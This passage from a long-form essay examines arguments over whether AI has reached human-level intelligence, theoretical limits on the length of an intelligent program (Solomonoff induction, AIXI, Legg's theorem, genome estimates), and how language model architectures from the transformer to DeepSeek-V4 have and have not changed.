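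Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith keep moving from "no known method can model these systems" to "no method could". They say they mean the second, and compare it to the impossibility of solving the halting problem. But they don't derive a contradiction, as Turing did to prove that result. They appeal instead to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have dismissed calculus in the same way.

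Step 3 seems even weaker. Nobody can predict what a particular woman will say at dinner tomorrow, but a machine in the conversation doesn't have to. It only has to say something sensible when its turn comes. As Rapaport puts it, a system needs only to get within the range of human ability, and people manage with incomplete models of the world. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and proves that no ladder is long enough.

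Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about what machines can do, so its predictions can be checked. They predicted that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did so, although he didn't believe it understood what it was writing. Conversation's dependence on a long past has also proved manageable, because attention lets a model use thousands of earlier tokens. Landgrebe and Smith can still point to failures, such as missing a pun or giving a routine reply in an emergency, but people make these mistakes too.

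### Definitions by performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few humans achieve it. They judge that leading language models have reached the first two levels.

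They also answer ten common objections. One is that language models have no body. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, they reply that people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio.

The philosopher Edward Feser rejected the whole approach within days in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to distinguish real intelligence from a simulation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal is too broad to distinguish it from pyrite, or fool's gold. In his view, being good at mathematics or language normally results from intelligence but isn't intelligence itself. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition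 to another.

The miner can solve his problem with better tests. Pyrite shatters under a hammer and is only about a quarter as dense as gold. If simulated intelligence is like pyrite, it should fail somewhere too, and a broad enough set of tasks should reveal the failure. Feser would say that gold passes the tests because of its inner nature, which is what matters. He then has to show that machines lack the nature of intelligence. He argues that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. This is Searle's argument about syntax, so anyone who thinks Searle begged the question will say the same about Feser.

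Feser also compares AI to stage magic. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however convincing they are, because we know what kind of methods they use. Likewise, he says, engineers design AI to simulate intelligence by methods that don't require any. The comparison works better for understanding than for problem-solving. A woman whom a magician pretends to saw in half is still in one piece afterward, but a program that "simulates" proving a theorem produces a proof that other people can check and use. Some simulations do accomplish the real thing, as Rapaport argues for processes that deal in information.

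It isn't clear that Feser's view rules out any achievement by a machine. He thinks that programs make mistakes because words match meanings only imperfectly. But he also thinks that more data or better algorithms can fix these mistakes, and that the result is a more convincing simulation. A reader commenting on his post asked him to name a behaviour that computers will never manage because it requires intelligence. Without such an example, his position is compatible with a machine that outperforms people at everything.

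No performance would satisfy Feser, but other critics of the *Nature* article made objections that evidence could settle. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then judge it by those tests. This is a good objection to relying on fluent conversation, but it is weaker when the test is a mathematical problem that nobody had solved. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models have solved some open problems but deny that success on individual tasks amounts to general intelligence. They want to see reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, a standard that a machine could meet and that is in line with Legg and Hutter's definition.

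## How short a program for intelligence could be

Landgrebe and Smith thought that human-level intelligence would require emulating an entire brain, which would take an enormous program. Some learning theorists have come to almost the opposite view, because they can define an ideally intelligent agent in a single line. But no computer can run that line, so it doesn't show how long a working program has to be.

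The usual measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity, because a tiny program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will reproduce them. The choice of programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to another.

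### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to work out how to predict the continuation of any sequence. His method takes every program whose output begins with the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

Here *x* is the data, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum runs over all the programs that fit the data. Marcus Hutter explains the weights with coin flips in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. If each bit fed to a computer were chosen by a coin flip, the chance of getting any particular 10-bit program would be 1 in 1,024.

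Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 10 bits, while one that prints these eight digits and then only 1s might take 18. The shorter program gets 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so if these were the only two candidates, Solomonoff's method would give the next digit a 99.6 per cent chance of being 0. The method works for data from any computable source. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that if a predictor that already knew the source would make *E* mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus a multiple of √*E*.

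Hutter's AIXI adds actions. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in cycle *k* like this, with brackets to show what each operation ranges over:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

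| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | A program that might be producing everything the agent observes. It must fit the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, including the imagined future |
| 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) | The program's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] | The total reward from now until the last cycle, *m* |
| Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) | An average over what the environment might do next |
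| max(*a*ₘ) | The assumption that the agent will choose the best action when that cycle comes |
| arg max(*a*ₖ) | The action to take now, which is the one with the highest average |

Suppose AIXI has two buttons, one cycle left and only two programs that fit its past. The 3-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The 5-bit program predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The left button scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and the right 1/32 × 3 = 0.094, so AIXI presses the left. If the 5-bit program predicted a reward of 5 for the right button, that button would score 0.156 and AIXI would press it instead. With many cycles left, pressing a button to find out which program is correct can raise the total reward, so AIXI explores without a separate rule for it.

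No agent can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. But nobody can build AIXI, because its sum over programs includes some that run forever without producing the next observation, and leaving them out would require solving the halting problem, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out.

Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right action, though nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable if its future has no fixed end. One reason is that when two actions are equally good, no finite calculation can show whether their values are exactly equal or differ by an amount still too small to detect. With a small change to the definition of future reward, an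 agent that accepts a nearly optimal action is limit-computable.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. It is still too slow to be practical, since there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. A much rougher approximation has learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

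Hutter argues that a one-line equation could well capture intelligence, because the rule *z* → *z*² + *c* generates endlessly intricate fractals. AIXI shows that a description of ideal behaviour can be very short. A program for perfect chess can also be very short if it searches every possible continuation, but no computer could finish that search, just as none could fully compute AIXI.

### Legg's theorem

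A practical program would have to be computable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that a computable predictor can't be both short and extremely general.

His proof uses a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Take a predictor that bets on whichever digit has been more common so far, and on 0 if there is a tie:

| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
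|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, an easy pattern to continue, but this predictor gets every digit wrong. The same method works against any computable predictor. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each prediction, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor.

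Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, in the sense that it eventually stops making mistakes. It never learns its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*:

*n* < *K*(contrary sequence) ≤ *K*(predictor) + *c*

*K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is the length of the short instruction. The predictor must therefore be at least about *n* bits long, even with unlimited data and computing power. A program that could learn every sequence of up to a million bits would need to be about a million bits long, roughly 16 times the length of microgpt.

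Legg also proved that predictors of about the required length exist, but that beyond a certain *n*, probably around 1,000, no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular program is one of them. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

An intelligent program could still start out short, because the theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A short program can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a short program can look for a repeating block and predict that it will repeat again. If its data consist of the same novel over and over, it will make many mistakes at first, then none, because it will have learned the whole novel from the data.

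The sequences that require a long predictor are also very unusual. Legg showed that one short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit, for large enough *n*, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate. For the hundredth digit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. The exceptions are practically impossible to compute, so a learner is unlikely to need to predict them. But Legg's program learns by trying every program of up to *n* bits. After 100 digits, it could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. So the theorem allows for a short learner, but the one in its proof is too slow to use.

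### The size of the genome

People learn quickly enough to be useful, and the instructions for building a person have a known length. In the appendix to his textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen used them to estimate how much information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs.
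2. Each base pair is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the difference is 250 million bits.
3. If half of that concerns the brain, the brain's share is 125 million bits.

At about 1 bit per letter, this is as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles. Nielsen thinks a group of people could understand it collectively.

The half in step 3 is a guess, as he admits. He also counts the letters that differ but not the information about where each one goes. The figure of 125 million is out of date too. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that apes differ more than earlier estimates suggested, and that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another. But many of these regions are repetitive, so they probably contain much less information than their length suggests.

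The most serious problem with Nielsen's estimate is that it leaves out whatever lets both chimpanzees and humans see, learn and remember. A program for a human brain would have to include those abilities. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the difference between the two species, but he gives no strong argument for this.

It is safer to count the whole genome, which must be an overestimate because it also builds the liver. *Lost in translation* compares its 6 billion bits to an old compact disc, and sets them against a low estimate for the brain's connections, or synapses:

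| Item | Arithmetic | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Brain difference from chimpanzees (Nielsen) | 125 million × 2 × ½ | 125 million |
| Human genome | 3 billion × 2 | 6 billion |
| Synapses, one bit each | 100 trillion × 1 | 100 trillion |
| Synapses, ten numbers each (Nielsen) | 100 trillion × 10 numbers | about 70 quadrillion |

Even on the low estimate, a list of the synapses would be about 17,000 times as long as the genome, so the genome can't contain one. But the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and Anthony Zador notes in *A critique of pure learning* that its genome can specify every connection. Naming the two neurons that a synapse joins takes 18 bits, so the complete list would take about 126,000 bits, twice the length of microgpt.

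In larger animals, the genome must contain rules for growing the connections instead. *Constructive connectomics* describes one possibility, in which cells inherit patterns of gene activity from their parent cells and growing nerve fibres follow the resulting gradients. A few rules could then produce many synapses, so counting synapses would overstate the information in a brain.

The genome is therefore a little like a training program, with synapses in place of weights. But Zador thinks animals function so well soon after birth because they rely heavily on innate mechanisms. A spider, for example, doesn't have to learn to spin a web. If so, part of the genome is more like weights that evolution has already trained, so a learning method alone might be even shorter than the genome.

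### One learning method or many

If the brain uses the same learning method everywhere, its program could be much shorter than if each region had its own. In an experiment Nielsen describes, published in April 2000, Mriganka Sur's team rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. That region then developed an orientation map, an arrangement found in the visual cortex in which neighbouring groups of cells respond to different orientations. The map was messier than usual but clearly recognisable. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions, so they could apparently see to some extent with the rewired region.

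This is good evidence that the input, not just the genes, shapes what a patch of cortex does. But the behavioural tests were crude, and because both regions belong to the cortex, the result can't show that the rest of the brain learns the same way.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence comes from many simple and very different processes working together, not from a single method. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote of this theory, which he called the *Society of Mind*. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of differently structured regions, many of them involved in different mental activities. Human universals such as music, pronouns and taboo words also suggest that evolution built in a lot of specific behaviour.

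Nielsen replies that the differences might all arise from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets do from gravity, but this is only a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It. More or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them build nuclear reactors. Evolution can't have provided a special mechanism for reactors, so some of the mechanisms must be very general. Minsky could accept this and still say that the generality comes from many mechanisms in combination.

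His view doesn't require an unmanageably long program either. As plain text with 40 characters to a line, Nielsen's 125 million bits would be about 390,000 lines of code, enough for 390 different mechanisms of a thousand lines each. That is shorter than the 500,000-line software project that *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of what AI can now translate into another programming language in under two weeks.

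### Whether data and computing count

Nielsen hoped for simple principles but didn't believe anyone would ever find a really short program for AI, meaning one of up to a thousand lines. He was writing before large language models, and by AI he meant a machine that at least matches human thinking. Karpathy says the 200 lines of microgpt contain the core algorithm of commercial models. If he is right and today's best models meet Nielsen's standard, Nielsen's doubt looks mistaken, though critics dispute that the models meet it.

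But training a commercial model also takes far more text than microgpt's list of names. A trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take up about 17 trillion bits, more than 6 million times the length of nanochat, Karpathy's ChatGPT-style system. If those bits count as part of the program, the program is far longer than a thousand lines.

I think it is fairer to leave the data out, because the genome estimates also leave out the years of experience that Nielsen acknowledges a child needs. Without its data and libraries, nanochat is about a fiftieth as long as even his 125 million bits, though it is much weaker than commercial systems.

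Computing power matters as much as program length. With unlimited computing power, a thousand lines would be plenty for a very general learner, since the short predictor in Legg's proof tries everything. The achievement of modern training programs is that they are short and also finish within months. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, and that getting closer to AIXI would require adding planning. They call the case for taking this approach all the way to superintelligence neither complete nor conclusive, and mention that current models still struggle to plan robustly and to keep learning.

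### Whether there is an understandable core

Cole Wyeth, one of Genewein's co-authors, thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible. Some people hope such a program would also be clear enough to trust, but Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that it wouldn't stay clear. He expects it to learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise".

If a file contains a pattern, a program can use the pattern to make the file shorter. A file that no program can shorten has no patterns left and looks random. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that has understood a great deal should look random from outside. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic about current models. Researchers have found dials and planned rhymes inside trained networks, so the networks are not pure noise yet.

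Wyeth also applies Legg's theorem to language models. The training program is simple, but the trained model that people use, which learns from the text in its prompt, is enormously complex. The model's complexity is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because nobody needs a model that can learn every possible sequence. Wyeth calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", which seems about right.

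A commenter on the essay makes the point more simply by asking whether the source code would contain the fact that tires are usually black. If so, the code would also need countless other facts and would be very complicated. If not, the program would have to learn such facts, and GPT-3 already had a simple learning algorithm. Wyeth concludes that a short program isn't necessarily safer, although he thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to safer programs.

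Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about that understanding. They point out that people once thought chemistry could never explain life, and that such claims have a terrible record. They also argue that the mind has regularities to discover. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke word for word, which suggests that a repeatable calculation produces it. These are good reasons to think that scientists can explain intelligence, but not that the explanation will be short. Biologists explained life without a vital force, but their account of a single cell fills many textbooks.

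Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no short, complete description of how a language model works, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be in a thousand different places. They compare this to a burning log. Nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but we know what fire is and how to start a fire. They mention Solomonoff's theory and the chess computer Deep Blue as evidence of progress towards a similar understanding of intelligence. However, nobody can run Solomonoff's method. Deep Blue's programmers wrote it by hand and understood it, but it could only play chess.

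## Whether a superintelligent system's code would look different

The prediction that a superintelligent system's code would look different from today's could be about its elementary operations, its architecture, or whether a reader could recognise the system's ability. The operations would almost certainly be the same, because every program on today's computers runs as the same small set of processor instructions, mostly for moving, comparing, adding and multiplying numbers. These instructions are enough to run any algorithm, a property called universality, so they could run both a scaled-up chatbot and a perfect copy of the brain's learning method. New hardware, such as quantum computers, could change the physical operations, but none of the main forecasts about AI depends on that.

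It is harder to say whether the architecture would change, and whether anyone could see the ability in it. The design behind today's models provides some evidence on both questions.

### Translation scores

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all leading language models descend from it, and microgpt is a miniature version. The paper's main results were BLEU scores of 28.4 for English-to-German translation and 41.8 for English-to-French. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with human ones. The German score beat the previous best by more than 2 points. The larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

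A careful reader in 2017 could have noticed that nothing in the design was specific to translation. The design also handled all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try it on images, audio and video. But the same formulas now run inside systems that solve open mathematical problems, and nobody had good grounds to predict that from the code or from a translation score of 28.4.

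Two years later, OpenAI released GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it and three smaller models to predict text from web pages. They then tested the models on tasks for which they had received no special training. In one of these, the model had to supply the last word of a passage, which people can manage only if they have read at least 50 tokens of it:

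| Weights | Layers | Numbers per token | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 | 46% |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | 55% |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | 60% |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | 63% |

The code of the four models differs mainly in the two settings in the middle columns. A programmer who compared the files would see one setting rise from 12 to 48 and the other from 768 to 1,600, but would have to run the models to find out how these changes affected what they can do.

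### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4

GPT-2 is also a good starting point for measuring architectural change, because its successors at the Chinese company DeepSeek are open and unusually well documented. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the larger of two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in enough detail for a comparison part by part:

| Part | GPT-2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 61 |
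| Numbers per token | 1,600 | 7,168 |
| Weights | 1.5 billion, all used for every token | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are used for each token |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens | about 128,000 tokens |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 33 trillion tokens |
| Position | A learned list for each position | A rotation that depends on position |
| Attention | Every token so far | Pooled groups of tokens, plus the latest 128 |
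| Feed-forward layer | One network | One shared network and 6 chosen from 384 |
| After each layer | Add the output to the token's list | Mix four lists, then add the output |
| Pre-training objective | The next token | The next token and the one after it |

The biggest differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are in the amount of training text and the number of weights. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, assuming about four bytes per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on over 3,000 times as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has about 1,000 times as many weights, but only 13 more layers.

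Some parts do work differently. GPT-2 compares the current token with every earlier one, which would mean a million comparisons per attention head at the end of a million-token text. Most layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternate between two shortcuts. One kind of layer pools the text into an entry for every 4 tokens, which makes 250,000 entries, and picks the best 1,024 with a scoring step that takes little compute. The other pools every 128 tokens and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens individually, so the main comparison covers 1,152 or about 7,900 entries instead of a million. The scoring step consists of multiplications, additions and ReLU.

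The connection between layers has changed too. In GPT-2, as in microgpt, each layer adds its output to the token's list of numbers:

next list = list + layer(list)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps four lists per token:

next lists = *B* × lists + *C* × layer(*A* × lists)

*A* blends the four lists into a single input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output among the lists, and *B* mixes the old lists with one another. An earlier version of this idea often made training unstable, because repeated mixing could make the numbers grow from layer to layer. DeepSeek prevents this by making every row and column of *B* add up to 1. With two lists, for instance, *B* might make each new list from 70 per cent of the corresponding old list and 30 per cent of the other. If their first numbers are 10 and 20, they become 13 and 17, which still add up to 30.

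For most of the weights, DeepSeek also replaced Adam with a newer optimizer, Muon. The gradients for a grid of weights often push hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon evens them out before it changes the weights. It multiplies the grid by itself in such a way that a push of strength *s* becomes:

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

A weak push of strength 0.1 grows to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. After eight rounds, two more with different coefficients bring every strength close to 1. These steps again use only multiplication and addition.

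These changes look large to an engineer, but small if the question is whether the program is a new kind of thing. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar GPT-2's structure is to that of models released five or six years later, and asks whether developers have only been refining the same architecture. DeepSeek says V4 retains the transformer. Most of the changes are also meant to improve efficiency. On a million-token text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the memory for earlier tokens that the company's previous model needed.

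Other companies have gone further. Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 layers of a different kind, Kimi Delta Attention, and only 24 of a more conventional kind, according to Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. The 69 layers don't keep a key and value for every earlier token. They keep a grid of numbers of fixed size as a memory and correct it at each token. Leaving out a step for forgetting, the rule is:

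new memory = memory + *β* × (value − what the memory recalls for this key) × key

If the memory recalls 3 for a key whose new value is 5, and *β* is 0.5, it will recall 4 the next time. The commuter corrected her bus formula in much the same way, but this correction happens while the model processes text, after training has finished. About three quarters of Kimi K3's layers therefore lack the formula that gave *Attention Is All You Need* its title. If architectures keep changing at this rate, a superintelligent system might share few components with GPT-2, even if no single change between them was revolutionary.

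DeepSeek's engineers also needed two remedies for sudden jumps in the loss. One picks the feed-forward networks for each token using a slightly older copy of the weights. The other, which they took from earlier work, clips certain numbers at 10. Both worked, but DeepSeek says a full theoretical understanding of them is still an open question. If the engineers couldn't completely explain the effect of code they wrote themselves, an outsider has little chance of judging a system's ability by reading its code.

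DeepSeek has kept changing the design since. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes applying Muon separately to each attention head, which worked better than treating the heads together. It also adds Engram to the architecture, a small lookup table of weights that the model consults for short runs of tokens.

### Which changes paid off

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which modifications to language models mattered. It starts from an earlier estimate that the models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that they needed about 1/22,000 of the computing to reach the same performance.

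One study ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. It replaced parts of a small modern transformer, such as the optimizer or the method of marking positions, with older versions and measured how much computing each variant needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped.

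That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some gains grow with the amount of computing, so they trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Without the parts introduced after 2017, a transformer improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those parts seem to give a roughly constant benefit.

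Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the following estimate. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of weights and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes that help at large scale therefore account for 88 per cent. One is a new architecture. The other hardly appears in the code, because it changes only two numbers, how many weights the model has and how much text it is trained on. Around 2020, developers believed that someone with 100 times the computing power should use about 29 times as many weights and only 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that both should grow about tenfold.

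The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest experimental models had fewer than 30 million weights, and the budgets of 2023 were thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. A small error in the LSTM's trend would therefore change the result a lot. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed its gap with the transformer, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers and far less time scaling LSTMs. Better data or many small improvements might account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. The study also stops at 2023, before most of the changes in DeepSeek-V4 and before the growth of reinforcement learning.

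If the finding is roughly right, it helps explain why nobody could recognise the transformer's potential in 2017, since an advantage that depends on scale looks modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea could even do worse than its rivals in small tests and better in large ones. So the architecture of a superintelligent system may already have been published in a paper with mediocre results. But there has been only one clear case of an architectural change this valuable, which is too few to tell how often such changes happen.

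### The software around the model

A system's ability also depends on its harness, the ordinary software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

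| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, with the same weights. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes something similar that OpenAI had noticed in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's.

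The extra software contains no knowledge of the games. It mostly stops the system from discarding reasoning the model has already done, like letting a chess player remember her plan between moves instead of relying on a few notes. Much of the ability must therefore have been in the model already. The harness can't explain the progress between models either. Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness, so TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair comparison, which is still about an eightfold increase.

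A near-perfect score on these games doesn't show that a system is superintelligent. ARC Prize declines to call Astra even a general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither. The result does show that someone could read every line of a model's architecture code, find nothing new, and miss a few hundred lines elsewhere that greatly change what the whole system can do.

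### Forecasts about the next architecture

People who expect today's methods to continue often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Programs with researchers' knowledge built in did better for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook them. He recommended search and learning because both keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

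If Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is right, superintelligent code should be general and contain little human expertise, much like microgpt. But its argument isn't specific to transformers, and a method that made better use of computing would fit it equally well. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models depend too heavily on human text, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The claim that scaling today's architecture will be enough is therefore stronger than Sutton's. The best evidence for it would be an open model with essentially the same layers as DeepSeek-V4 that outperformed experts at nearly all intellectual work after only further training at a larger scale. Progress in closed models is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't check what changed inside them.

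Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made nearly the opposite forecast in 2025. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The human cortex uses more or less one learning method throughout, and the instructions for the brain fit into a small genome.
2. That one design produced farming, science and rockets without any change to the design.
3. Nobody knows how the method works, so an important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.
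4. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know.
5. Superintelligence will therefore come from the undiscovered algorithm and not from language models.

Byrnes expects this algorithm to be fairly simple and to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human-level ability, and that getting from the first clearly relevant version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. On his view, the code would look quite different from a transformer's but might be just as short and dull.

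Step 3 is hard to deny. Step 4 is now the weak point, because reinforcement learning rewards answers that aren't in the training text, and GPT-6 Astra has proved and disproved conjectures that no person had settled. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is a special case, since a program can check the answers. His own example of something language models will never do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

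Byrnes's hardware estimate is also open to question. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100,000 gigabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card, though a program wouldn't have to copy the synapses one by one. His view would be confirmed if a small team trained a system on a desktop computer, without a library of human text to imitate, and it gradually reached human-level understanding.

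Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also rejects language models as the route. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his long-standing arguments is that a model which writes one token at a time will sooner or later go wrong. If each token has a chance *e* of leading the answer astray, then:

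P(the whole answer is right) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 1 chance in 22,000. This formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Models now routinely review their own reasoning, and one that notices and corrects a mistake can do much better. They have also produced long proofs that pass a computer's check, which would be nearly impossible if the formula applied to them.

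LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things. He wants systems to learn how the world behaves from video by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His objection to language models is thus partly about the learning objective. The networks he and his colleagues have trained this way are largely transformers, so the code could differ from a language model's in its objective and still have most of the same layers. LeCun's view would gain a lot of support if such a system learned to work in an unfamiliar kitchen after a few hours of practice while robots based on language models still needed thousands of demonstrations.

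The psychologist Gary Marcus expects a hybrid, in which neural networks work alongside programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In an experiment from the 1990s, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in 0. A person who saw 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 would expect 1111 to come out as 1111. The network gave 1110, because its training had never required a 1 in the last place. A symbolic program would contain the rule "output = input", which holds for any number. Marcus concluded that neural networks are poor at applying rules beyond the range of their examples.

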